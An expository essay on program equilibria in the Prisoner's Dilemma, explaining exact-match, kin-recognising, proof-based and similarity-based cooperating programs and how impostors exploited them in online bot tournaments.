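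A player who relies on proofs also needs an opponent whose behaviour can be analysed that way. A grounded FairBot only has to run its opponent, which it can do even if the opponent is a large neural network that nobody understands. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer think it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of such a network, so they prefer simulation. A player who relies on proofs must also keep their own program simple enough for others to analyse. Filan and Oesterheld both read the proof-based results partly as a metaphor for agents with well-founded beliefs about each other, although Filan said he didn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem would hold for beliefs that fall short of proof.

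Both kinds of FairBot need the opponent's actual program, either to run it or to reason about it, which Duclaux and colleagues call a strong assumption. The developer of an AI model may let others query it but keep its internal workings private, and two AI agents may know little more about each other than that they come from the same company or model family. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that received less information about each other sustained less cooperation.

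## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

The *exact-match program* needs neither simulations nor proofs, only a comparison of two texts. Barasz and colleagues nicknamed it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. In Tennenholtz's notation, P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two players' programs, and the whole program takes three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate
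ELSE defect
STOP
```

### Why the comparison ends and the pair is stable

A computer can compare two texts one character at a time, stopping at the first difference or at the end of the shorter text. If the shorter text has n characters, this takes at most n + 1 steps. The exact-match program never runs its opponent, so it chooses an action even against a program that would run forever.

Call the program M. The proof that a pair of Ms is an equilibrium in the standard game is short.

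1. If both players submit M, the texts are identical, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3.
2. Suppose Row submits any other program instead. Column's M finds a difference and defects.
3. Against a defector, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row's payoff is therefore at most 1, whatever the new program does.
4. Row loses at least 2 by switching, and so would Column.

The same proof works for any gift G above 1, since switching programs lowers a player's payoff from G to at most 1. The grounded FairBot needs an ε small enough for the size of the gift, but M has no parameter to adjust. M cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate in return, so no one can exploit it and its owner never gets 0.

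### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario described a program of this kind in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". J. V. Howard independently reached the same result in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and learned of McAfee's article just before his own went to print.

In 1966, Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position should each cooperate, because they must reach the same conclusion, just as two good students must get the same answer to a sum. Howard started from this argument but left aside whether it is sound. He assumed that the players know each other's programs, rather than that they know each other to be rational. The idea came from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with the code numbers of their programs written on their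 foreheads.

Howard then imagined a tournament in which players can't recognise individuals but can read their opponents' programs. There are five exact-match programs and five that always defect, and every program plays the other nine once. With the standard payoffs, a defector gets 1 from every game, for a total of 9. An exact-match program gets 3 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 17. In Howard's version, mutual cooperation gives each player only 2, so an exact-match program totals 13 and a defector still totals 9.

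Howard argued that a small group of invaders would do badly in a population of exact-match programs and die out. Nakayama checked this in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* for the standard game with three programs: always cooperate, always defect, and exact match. If everyone always defects, a few exact-match programs can enter because they get 1 against defectors, as defectors do against each other, and 3 against their own copies. A defector who enters a population of exact-match programs gets 1, while the residents get 3 against each other. So of the three programs, only exact match can resist newcomers, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

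Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, compared three reasons a player might give for cooperating.

- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" doesn't determine an action when both players follow it.
- "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires each player to know the other's intentions, which depend on the player's own action.
- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" has neither problem, and a machine can carry it out.

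Howard had judged his program by its success in a population. Rubinstein treated the choice of machine as a game and observed that it is an equilibrium for both players to choose the self-recognising machine. He extended the result to every *enforceable* outcome. An outcome is enforceable if each player has an action that limits the other to at most the payoff the other gets in that outcome. In the standard game, 3,3 and 1,1 are enforceable, but 4,0 is not, because the player who gets 0 can always get at least 1 by defecting.

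In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to give up some private disk space for public use, and a shared computer runs their programs. He also extended the method to any number of players and to actions chosen at random.

### Matching as a trigger for punishment

The exact-match program follows a plan (cooperate) if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise carries out a punishment (defect). Tennenholtz's folk theorem relies on the fact that both parts can be replaced. The plan can be any combination of actions, including random ones, that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. The punishment holds a player who submits a different program to their minimax payoff.

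For a game with n players, the program stores a planned action for each player and the action each player takes to punish each of the others. When it runs for a player, it compares its text with each of the other programs in turn. At the first mismatch, it takes that player's action for punishing the mismatched program's owner and stops. If every text matches, it takes the player's planned action. A keyword, MYINDEX, gives the number of the player the program is running for, so all players can submit the same text and still act differently.

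The plan need not be fair. Suppose Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q. In the standard game, their expected payoffs are

Row: 3q + 1 − p  Column: 3p + 1 − q.

Suppose the shared program makes Column always cooperate and Row cooperate half the time. Row then gets 3.5 and Column gets 1.5. If either player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Row's probability of cooperating could be as low as 1/3, which would give Row 3⅔ and Column exactly 1, the same as Column gets from mutual defection. Below 1/3, Column would get less than 1 and would do better to submit "always defect".

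Tennenholtz's players randomise separately, so in some games they can't reach every average of the possible outcomes. For example, they can't use a shared coin toss to choose between two outcomes. This doesn't limit them in the standard game, where the two formulas are linear in p and q and separate randomising can produce any average of the four outcomes.

The theorem shows that many equilibria exist but gives the players no way to choose between them. Row prefers the program text that gives Row 3.5 and Column 1.5, while Column prefers the one with those payoffs reversed. If each submits their favourite, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. The same happens if only one player submits the text for the even split.

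### Danielson's more tolerant programs

Danielson wanted programs that could cooperate with more than their own copies. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson built "moral robots" that did better than amoral competitors in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Philipps's *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994), Danielson wrote the players in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, so that they could recognise each other's strategies and predict each other's moves.

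Some of these players followed constrained maximization and others reciprocal cooperation. Programs can only approximate these rules, because no program can work out how every possible opponent would respond to it. Constrained maximization cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and reciprocal cooperation cooperates with conditional cooperators of other designs. An exact-match program rejects both kinds of opponent, so comparing texts for equality can have been at most one step in Danielson's designs.

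Philipps reports that Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator, which exploits unconditional cooperators, a "moral monster". Danielson replied that, in evolutionary terms, players who cooperate with unconditional cooperators help them survive, and so also support the defectors who exploit them. Philipps rejected this as a basis for morality, arguing that by the same reasoning a state could eliminate careless people to deprive profiteers of their income.

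The exact-match program also gets 4 against an unconditional cooperator, but it defects only because the texts differ. It would also defect against a conditional cooperator with a different text, and so get less than it would from mutual cooperation.

### An extra space

An exact-match program gets the following payoffs in the standard game.

| Opponent | Exact-match program | Opponent's payoff |
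|---|---|---|
| **Its own copy** | 3 | 3 |
| **The same program with an extra space** | 1 | 1 |
| **Proof-based FairBot or PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **Grounded FairBot, ε = 0.01** | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 4 | 0 |

The program gets a payoff of 3 only against an exact copy of itself. It defects against the version with an extra space, which follows the same rule, just as it does against a program that always defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls equilibria of Tennenholtz's kind "very brittle" for this reason.

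Texts can differ in more than spacing. A programmer might reverse the condition and write "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Row might refer to the opponent as "player 2" while Column writes "player 1". Tennenholtz's condition, P1 = P2, avoids this second difference because it reads the same for both players. Barasz and colleagues note that two exact-match programs will defect against each other if they encode programs as numbers in different ways.

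If a program has 20 places where an extra space would not change its behavior, it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equivalent versions. Two players who each picked one at random would match about once in a million games. With k equally likely versions, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2/k, which is close to the payoff from mutual defection unless k is very small.

Howard counted any data a program uses as part of the program, so two copies also stop matching if they have stored records of different past games.

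Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then differ in everything else, including their records, provided the subroutine didn't consult them. This also answered the objection that two players with the same program are one individual and so aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that programs that share one subroutine are separate individuals, much as twins are.

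The narrower test can fail because a program could contain the shared subroutine and never call it. The test must therefore establish that the subroutine chooses the opponent's action, not just that it appears in the opponent's text. A similar problem arises in biology with the *green-beard effect*, in which a gene would give its carriers a visible label and make them help others who have the label. A mutant with the label but without the helpfulness could exploit the rest. Howard pointed out that matching whole programs avoids this problem because the label is then the gene itself.

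### Rival cliques

Small differences between program texts can divide a population into groups that never cooperate with each other. Howard foresaw this and remarked that hostility over minute differences was "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues compare the result to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

A player's average payoff depends on how many others share its exact text. If 100 players with the same text all play each other once, they average 3 per game. If they are instead split into ten groups of ten, each with its own text, each player meets 9 copies and 90 outsiders and averages (9 × 3 + 90 × 1)/99, or about 1.18. This is barely better than the 1 they would get from universal defection, even though all 100 players follow the same rule.

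With two cliques of 60 and 40, players in the larger one average about 2.19 per game and those in the smaller one about 1.79. If successful programs multiply, the larger clique will take over, whatever the text of its program is. A new program with a better design would face the same disadvantage unless many copies of it entered together.

### Agreeing on a text

In Oesterheld's summary of Tennenholtz's proposal, both players submit the same version of the program. The game doesn't specify which version, or even which programming language. Tennenholtz assumed that the players had agreed on the language.

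Agreeing on the text as well may not require much more of the players. If they can talk before they submit their programs, they can choose a text, and neither then has any reason to break the agreement, because a player who expects the other to submit the agreed text loses at least 2 by submitting a different one. In the ordinary game, by contrast, a player who expects the other to keep a promise to cooperate gains 1 by defecting. The players therefore don't need a court to enforce their agreement, as long as a computer faithfully runs the programs they submit.

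Players can coordinate by copying a published program instead of talking. If Row publishes a program and Column sees it in time, Column gets 3 by copying it and at most 1 by submitting anything else. *Artificial Morality* likewise recommends communication and the copying of principles. But publishing first gives a player an advantage. Row could publish the text that gives Row 3.5 and Column 1.5, and Column would still do better by copying it than by refusing. If both publish at once, they again have to choose between texts.

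Strangers who can't communicate and have no published standard to follow can't use either remedy. A player who has agreed on different texts with different partners also needs to know which partner they are facing before submitting a program.

### Lists of accepted programs

Barasz and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and with any program on a list it carries. The list must contain only programs that will cooperate back, which rules out the obvious candidates.

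Suppose two rival cliques use exact-match programs, one M and the other N. A peacemaker writes a program that cooperates with M, with N, and with its own copies. When it plays M, it cooperates, but M defects because the two texts differ. The peacemaker gets 0 and M's owner gets 4. The same happens against N. It is a mistake for a program to cooperate with any other exact-match program, because that program cooperates only with its own copies.

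A proof-based FairBot is a better entry in the list because it can prove from the list that the program will cooperate with it. It therefore cooperates, and both get 3. Howard described another case in which a list works. A program on a fast computer has time to predict the move of a program on a slow one, and makes the same move. The slow program's author stores a listing of the fast program and has the slow program cooperate with it. If several authors do this separately, their slow programs cooperate with the fast one and with their own copies, but not with each other. The fast program gets 3 against each of them and does best.

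Two programs can't each store the other's complete text, because each would have to be longer than the other. The technique that lets a program reproduce its own text avoids this problem. Howard noted that it could produce two programs that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. Rubinstein's extension to other enforceable outcomes uses a similar pair, with one machine for each player. Such programs have to be designed together, so they still depend on prior agreement.

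Updating a list creates new mismatches. If the author adds an entry, the program's text changes, and the old version's list doesn't include the new text, so the old version defects. If the new version lists the old one as a friend, it cooperates and gets 0. The owners have to replace every copy at once or accept that old and new versions won't both cooperate when they meet.

Barasz and colleagues object more generally that someone has to work out beforehand which programs deserve to be on the list, and the program adds nothing to that reasoning. They mention that a schema, a pattern that many texts can fit, could replace the individual entries. It could cover all versions of a program that differ only in extra spaces, for example, but its author would have to make sure that every program fitting the pattern cooperates with every other.

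## Looser tests of whether two programs are alike

The exact-match program rejects a copy of itself that has an extra space. A looser test would accept that copy, along with other programs that would cooperate in return. It would also have to reject impostors, which are programs written to pass the test and then defect. Programmers and theorists have tried checking whether the other program contains a code word, shares an origin with the first, behaves identically to it, can be proved to take a matching action, or refrains from exploiting its opponent.

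### Code words

Suppose everyone willing to cooperate puts an agreed word in their program, and the program cooperates with any program whose text contains that word. Differences in spacing and other wording no longer matter, but the test ignores what the other program does. If Column submits such a program, Row gets 3 by submitting one too, but 4 by submitting a program that always defects and has the word in a comment. A pair of code-word programs is therefore not an equilibrium, and anyone who knows the word can exploit these programs as easily as they could exploit one that always cooperates.

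The green-beard effect in biology has the same weakness. Nakayama mentions the economist Arthur Robson's "secret handshake" mutant, which cooperates with others that give the same signal, and his "sucker punch" mutant, which cheats.

In 2013, users of the online forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a one-shot tournament in which each program could read and run its opponent. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The entry in last place looked for particular words in its opponent's code. It cooperated with a program that never cooperated with anyone, because that program's text contained "quine". It would also have cooperated with a program that always defects, because such a program doesn't contain "quine", "eval" or "thread".

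The program containing "quine" was a copier that also checked whether opponents could reproduce their own text properly. Its author had expected more mutual cooperation and did not intend the program as a forgery. Another entrant, whose program tried to recognise itself, invited everyone in later tournaments to add the word "LightninRoy" to their code, though an exploiter could add it too. Oesterheld told Filan he thought the winner had contained the expected words and defected anyway, but that description better fits the program with "quine", which tied for fourth place.

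The JavaScript tournament that Filan entered was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a limit of 240 characters per program. The rules and scores are in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* One entry cooperated with any program containing "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate. A defector could pass this test by putting those characters in a comment. The entry scored 55.0, below the 57.0 for always defecting and the average of 59.5. Another entry cooperated with its own copies and with any program that didn't contain "Math", which JavaScript programs normally use to make random choices. It scored 48.0. Filan said that many entrants had treated some string as meaning "I will cooperate with you", which he thought didn't quite make sense.

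The organiser also gave each program an ID number, and some entries cooperated only with favoured IDs. A program can't forge its ID by changing its text, but other programs can't tell from the ID how it decides. Four of these entries favoured the winner, though the winner's author calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without them.

Signals in the moves are just as easy to copy. In a classroom contest in 2001, a group of students agreed that their programs would open a repeated game with the moves 2, 0, 2, cooperate with any program that did the same, and attack the rest. Three members submitted programs that gave the signal but also cooperated with outsiders. Every program started with a score of 100, and after one round the three had about 130, while the members who kept to the agreement had about 98.

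A check that compares a long stretch of text is harder to fool than one that looks for a single word, but a player fooled such a check in *The Darwin Game* (2020), a LessWrong contest modelled on the classroom contest. A group agreed to submit clones, each of which checked that its opponent contained the group's shared code. After the shared code, each member could add their own code for later rounds. One member noticed that Python's line-splitting function treats a certain invisible character as a line break, but the Python interpreter doesn't. The member started a comment and replaced the real line breaks after that point with this character, which turned the rest of the shared code into one long comment. The clones' check still found the right text, but the interpreter skipped the commented part and ran the member's own code.

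The impostor cooperated with the clones and played its own strategy against everyone else. *The Darwin Game* reports that it took the lead in an unofficial run "off the backs of the Clone Army". In the official run, it was the only program to survive. The impostor contained the shared text, but that text no longer controlled its moves. Comparing a single subroutine, as Howard suggested, has the same weakness.

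One reader of the contest pointed out that a private password would work as long as its owners kept it secret. It would also exclude every honest player who didn't know it.

### Programs with a common ancestor

A safer way to loosen exact matching is to allow only changes that can't affect what a program does. Nakayama used this idea in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2000) to extend Howard's self-recognising program to a family of programs.

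A program's descendants are made by adding any number of instructions to its end from a short list of redundant ones, which have no effect on the rest of the program. If the list has two instructions, a program has 2ⁿ descendants with exactly n additions, and so 2,046 with between one and ten. Two programs are *kin* if they have a common ancestor, counting each program as its own ancestor. A computer can check this by removing the redundant instructions from the end of each program's text and comparing what remains.

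A kin-recognising program cooperates with its kin and defects against everything else. Its definition looks circular, like the regress of conditions, because the program must recognise opponents that can recognise opponents, and so on. Nakayama avoids this regress with the *second recursion theorem*, a result about programs that refer to themselves. Every program has a code number. The proof that a kin-recognising program exists takes three steps.

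1. Let h(x, y) be "cooperate" if programs x and y are kin, and "defect" if they aren't. A computer can check kinship, so it can compute h.
2. The theorem states that for any computable rule h there is a program e whose output on every input y is h(e, y). In effect, a programmer can write a program as though it already had its own code number.
3. This program e cooperates with y if e and y are kin, and otherwise defects.

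All of e's kin are also kin-recognising programs. They behave exactly as e does and have the same kin, so any two members of the family cooperate. An impostor can't join, because adding redundant instructions never turns a cooperator into a defector. The family can also resist newcomers, for the same reason that a population of exact-match programs can.

This security depends on the listed instructions really being redundant and on each program receiving its opponent's true code number. Nakayama considers only "honest players", which excludes programs that report a false code number.

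The test accepts padding but not rewording. If a programmer reverses the order of two independent instructions, the new program does the same thing but falls outside the family. Programs from different families also defect against each other, even if they all follow the kin-recognising rule.

A program outside the family can even cooperate with a member that defects against it. For example, suppose an exact-match program M stores its own code number as a fixed value. Someone copies M and adds a comment, but leaves the stored number unchanged. The new program, Z, still cooperates with M and defects against everything else. When Z plays M, Z cooperates and gets 0, while M defects because Z is not M, and gets 4. Two copies of Z defect against each other and get 1 each.

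Tennenholtz's version avoids this accident because it compares the two texts as they are. Adding a comment to it produces a new exact-match program that cooperates with its own copies.

Nakayama proves that every kin-recognising program has a self-sacrificing counterpart. A computer can check whether a program belongs to the family but not, in general, whether it behaves as the family does. The two sets therefore differ, so at least one program behaves like the family without belonging to it. This program cooperates with every family member, and they all defect against it. Such programs tend to die out because they get 0 against the family and only 1 against their own copies. Nakayama attributes their existence to the limits of computation. If players could recognise every program that behaved as they did, no such program would be left outside the family.

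### The same behaviour against every opponent

One could instead ignore the programs' text and call two programs alike if they choose the same action against every possible opponent. But no general test for this exists, even if the programs being compared always choose an action.

No program can always tell whether two programs behave alike. Let P be the program that always cooperates, and let H be any program. Let Q be a program that reads its opponent's code number y and runs H for y steps. Q defects if H has finished by then, and otherwise it cooperates. If H runs forever, Q always cooperates, like P. If H ever finishes, Q defects against every opponent whose code number is large enough. A program that could always tell whether P and Q behave alike could therefore tell whether H ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every H.

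*Rice's theorem* is a similar result about programs in general, including those that may run forever. It covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. No program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

Testing two programs against more opponents can prove that they differ, since one disagreement is enough, but no finite number of agreements can prove that they are the same. Q might cooperate with the first billion opponents and defect against the next.

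Participants in the 2013 tournament disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that source code analysis is unreliable unless the opponent's author made the program easy to analyse, and suggested that entrants supply computer-checked proofs about their own programs. Another replied that a program can still treat large classes of opponents correctly. For example, it can cooperate with every unconditional cooperator and defect against every unconditional defector by running the opponent once against some fixed program and copying the result. Rice's theorem only rules out a program that cooperates with every unconditional cooperator and defects against all other opponents.

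The theorem also prevents Nakayama's families from merging. A program that could recognise every kin-recognising program could cooperate with all of them, whatever their family. But Nakayama shows that recognising them is harder than telling whether a program halts. A computer can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, whereas no procedure can confirm every kin-recogniser or rule out every program that isn't one.

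Even a perfect test of behaviour would use the wrong standard. It would group M with Z, the program M exploits, because the two behave identically against every opponent. They choose different actions when they meet because M receives Z's text and Z receives M's. The test would also separate programs that differ only in wording. Filan pointed out that two exact-match programs with differently worded conditions behave differently, since each cooperates only with its own text. Filan tentatively suggested comparing how programs behave towards "impartial" programs, starting from one simple example and building up the definition from there.

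### A proof that the two actions match

A player needs to know only whether the two actions will match in this particular game. Vladimir Slepnev, whom Barasz and colleagues credit with FairBot, described a program that searches for a proof that it and its opponent will choose the same action. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When two copies of this program meet, each has to prove that A's action against A equals A's action against A, where A is the program's text. The proof takes one line, whatever the action is. The original FairBot, by contrast, needs Löb's theorem to cooperate even with an exact copy.

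If someone rewords one of the programs, the one-line proof no longer works. The Löb argument for two FairBots still works, because a proof that both programs cooperate also proves that their actions match. As with FairBots, the two programs can have different search limits and axioms, provided the limits are large enough and the axioms have enough in common.

An impostor can't pass this test if the axioms prove only true statements. When the program finds a proof that the two actions match, they do match. The program then cooperates, so its opponent must cooperate too.

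To cooperate, Critch, Dennis and Russell's program only needs to find a proof, within a fixed length, that *if* it cooperates, its opponent does too. For two copies, the proof is again trivial, because the statement has the form "if X, then X". Against an unconditional cooperator, the program can prove that the opponent cooperates, which implies the conditional, so it cooperates and gets 3. Against a program that always defects, it finds no proof, so it defects and gets 1.

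A 2013 entrant tried to implement this condition. The program was meant to cooperate if the opponent would cooperate in return, but it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, and scored 25 points against the winner's 39.

It's debatable whether such a program tests for similarity or predicts its opponent. With no limit on the search, the two come to the same thing:

1. Suppose it is provable that "if I cooperate, the other cooperates".
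2. The proof system can verify that this proof exists. It can therefore prove that the program will find it and cooperate.
3. Combining this with the conditional, it can prove that the other program cooperates.

Conversely, a proof that the other program cooperates also proves the conditional. The program therefore cooperates exactly when its opponent's cooperation is provable, which is the definition of FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* makes the same point about Slepnev's condition.

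A limited proof search preserves some of the difference between testing for similarity and predicting the opponent's action. The program can recognise an exact copy with a very short proof, even if its limit is too low for FairBot's argument. For close copies, it works as a similarity test, and its prediction follows from the match. Against an unconditional cooperator, it only makes a prediction, because the opponent's action has no connection with its own.

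### A disposition not to exploit

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a LessWrong post from 2026, looks for a shared disposition instead. It calls a program "nice" if the program won't try to exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. If nice programs cooperated with each other and defected against the rest, they might avoid the grounded FairBot's long simulations, including those that multiply when there are several opponents.

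The post's first test runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates. If the opponent cooperates, so does the tester. A grounded FairBot passes after two nested calls, and the tester also passes its own test. The sample entry in the 2013 announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, used the same test.

An impostor can detect the probe because it can read whichever program it faces. The post's impostor runs its opponent with an empty input in place of a program. An unconditional cooperator ignores its input and cooperates, so the impostor cooperates with it and passes the probe. In the real game, the tester tries to run the empty input and causes an error, so the impostor defects and gets 4 while the tester gets 0. Blocking this trick wouldn't help much, because an opponent can distinguish an unconditional cooperator from the tester in other ways.

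A similar impostor had already appeared in 2013. It cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated, and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. It would have passed the sample entry's probe. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times to reduce the effect of chance, this entry had the highest average score, 37.08.

The probe also rejects some programs that would return the tester's cooperation. PrudentBot, for example, fails because it exploits unconditional cooperators.

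The post's second test inspects the opponent's code without running the original program. The inspector replaces every call to itself in that code with "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program could still defect. The idea is that a nice program defects only when a simulation shows its opponent defecting, so it should not defect once every simulation returns "cooperate". The grounded FairBot passes because the edit makes both of its branches cooperate. The edit also removes the circular part of the problem, because the edited program no longer simulates the inspector.

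A program can exploit this edit by cooperating only if the inspector would cooperate with a program that always defects. The inspector would never do that, so the program always defects against it. But the edit changes the result of that check to "cooperate", so the edited program takes a branch that the real one never takes, and the inspector wrongly accepts the program.

The post's remedy is to replace only calls that check how the inspector treats this opponent. The rules would also have to forbid programs from copying or renaming their opponent, because otherwise an exploiter could disguise the call. Even with these restrictions, two problems remain.

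When an inspector plays against its own copy, both defect and get 1. An inspector never simulates how its opponent will play against it, so the copy contains no simulation for the edit to replace, and the analysis can't determine what the copy will do. A proof-based FairBot doesn't run its opponent either, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

To fix this, the inspector would have to treat inspection as another way of finding out what an opponent does, and replace the result with "cooperate". But inspectors inspect an *edited* version of their opponent. If the fix covers edited versions, an exploiter can rewrite the inspector as a program that always defects and inspect that, and the inspector will replace the result with "cooperate". If the fix doesn't cover them, inspectors still fail to recognise each other.

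The other problem arises with BudgetBot, a program that simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action, but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. The inspector correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice, so it cooperates. If BudgetBot can't finish simulating the inspector in time, it defects. BudgetBot then gets 4 and the inspector gets 0, even though BudgetBot would have cooperated if the simulation had finished.

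The edit hides this danger by replacing the slow simulation with an instant answer, so the time limit never matters during the inspection. One reader suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates. This would make the limit an explicit part of the game, but a program could still run out of steps before reaching a conclusion.

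### Niceness as a matter of proof

A commenter on the post noticed that niceness resembled a definition in another post published within two hours of it. That post, *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, defines *betrayal* as defecting against an opponent that provably cooperates. A player is *fair* if it cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent won't betray it, and defects otherwise. The post credits the underlying idea to James Payor.

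With this definition, it's easy to show that two fair players cooperate.

1. Suppose there is a proof that someone cooperates with a fair player. Betrayal requires defecting, so there is also a proof that this opponent won't betray the fair player. The fair player therefore cooperates. This means that a fair player never betrays anyone.
2. If both players can prove that the other is fair, each can prove that the other won't betray it. Both cooperate.

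Unlike the inspector, a fair player recognises its own copy. It is also safe from impostors, provided that its axioms prove only true statements. If the fair player finds a proof that its opponent won't betray it, there is also a proof that the fair player will cooperate. Defecting would then be a betrayal, which the first proof rules out.

This version of niceness works, but by Löb's theorem a fair player is equivalent to the proof-based FairBot, so it isn't a new alternative to prediction. The new definition makes it easier to see why two such programs cooperate, but they still have to search for proofs, and a limited search can still fail.

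*Is there only one FairBot?* found that Slepnev's and Payor's conditions both led back to FairBot, and asked whether any similar proof-based program that cooperates with itself and can't be exploited must be FairBot. A reader supplied a counterexample, a program that cooperates if it can prove that *a proof exists* that its opponent cooperates. It cooperates with its own copies and never with a defector.

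PrudentBot nevertheless cooperates with FairBot and defects against this program, even though the program behaves as PrudentBot requires. PrudentBot's extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, is enough to prove that FairBot defects against "always defect". To show the same of the new program, PrudentBot would have to prove that Peano arithmetic plus that axiom is consistent, which it can't do from those axioms.

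### False acceptance and false rejection

A test makes a *false acceptance* when it treats an exploiter as similar and cooperates with it. It makes a *false rejection* when it defects against a willing cooperator. The tests differ in which of these errors they allow:

| Test | A willing cooperator it rejects | An exploiter it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Code word** | One without the word | A defector with the word in a comment |
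| **Common ancestor** | A kin-recogniser from another family | None, if the listed instructions are redundant |
| **Proof that the actions match** | One that needs a longer proof than the limit allows | None, if the axioms prove only true statements |
| **Run against "always cooperate"** | PrudentBot | A program that detects the probe |
| **Inspection of edited code** | The inspector's own copy | A defector that disguises its calls |

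In a single game, wrongly rejecting a program can reduce a player's payoff more than wrongly accepting one. A player who accepts a defector gets 0 instead of 1, but if two willing cooperators reject each other, each gets 1 instead of 3. Suppose a fraction s of the programs that pass a test will cooperate if accepted and defect if rejected, while the rest always defect. Accepting all of them gives an average payoff of 3s, and rejecting all of them gives 1. A player facing a fixed population therefore does better by accepting them if s is above 1/3, meaning that fewer than two-thirds always defect.

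But opponents who choose their programs strategically aren't a fixed population. If they know of even one impostor that passes the test, they can submit it and get 4 instead of 3, which is enough to destroy the cooperative equilibrium, however rare such programs were before. A false rejection doesn't create this incentive, so the exact-match program can be stable even though it rejects almost everyone.

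Mutual cooperation also requires both players to accept each other. If two willing cooperators each recognise the other 90% of the time, independently, they both cooperate in 81% of games. In another 18%, only one cooperates and gets 0, although neither was designed to exploit the other. The inspector likewise gets 0 when it cooperates and BudgetBot runs out of time.

No program that always reaches a decision can cooperate with every program that would cooperate with it and defect against all the others. If one could, its choice would show whether any given program cooperates with it, which is impossible to determine in general by Rice's theorem. So a program that always reaches a decision and can't be exploited must defect against some opponent that would have cooperated.

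## Cooperation based on a noisy similarity score

All the tests described so far give a yes-or-no answer. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (NeurIPS 2023), Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Roger Grosse, Vincent Conitzer and Jakob Foerster instead give each player's program a single number that measures how different the two programs are. The program's author decides how much difference it will tolerate.

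"Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium" identifies three problems with the ordinary program game. First, players can rarely read each other's full source code. Second, when they can, the game has many equilibria, some of them very bad for one or both players. Third, the game is poorly suited to neural networks, because a network that reads its opponent needs an input at least as large as itself, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. A single similarity score requires much less disclosure and can be given as input to any network.

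### Policies that take a number as input

Each player submits a *policy*, a rule that takes one number and returns an action or a probability for each action. A *difference function* takes the two policies and produces two numbers, one as input to each policy. The numbers may include random noise, so the two policies can receive different ones. If Row submits π₁ and Column submits π₂, and the function produces d₁ and d₂, then Row's action is π₁(d₁) and Column's is π₂(d₂). The players receive the payoffs of the underlying game for those actions.

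Simulations cannot nest here, because no step depends on a later one. The players submit their policies, the difference function compares them, and each policy then turns the number it receives into an action. Unlike a policy that copies its opponent, the policy "cooperate if the number is at most 1/2" doesn't refer to an opponent, so anyone can work out what it does with 0.3 or 0.8. The difference function can therefore compare two policies' instructions, or their outputs for a list of trial numbers, without running either policy against the other.

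The definition allows any difference function, even one that encodes the other policy's complete text in the digits of a single real number. With such a function, the game would in effect be a program game again. Oesterheld and colleagues are interested in functions that measure difference in some ordinary sense, and most of their theory concerns which functions do this.

### A worked example with thresholds

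A *threshold policy* follows one strategy if the number is at most some threshold and another if it is higher. In the standard game, the useful threshold policies cooperate up to the threshold and defect above it, so the threshold alone describes the policy. Let the difference between two such policies be the distance between their thresholds plus noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each player.

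Suppose Row's threshold is 1/2 and Column's is 3/4. The distance is 1/4, so each policy receives 1/4 plus its own noise. Row's policy cooperates if its total is at most 1/2. This requires noise of at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time. Column's policy cooperates if its total is at most 3/4, which happens half the time. Row's expected payoff is 3 × 1/2 + 3/4 = 2.25, and Column's is 3 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.25.

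Here are the results for some other pairs.

| Row's threshold | Column's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 3, 3 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 90% | 95% | 2.95, 2.75 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 2, 2 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 25% | 50% | 2.25, 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 2.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 4, 0 |

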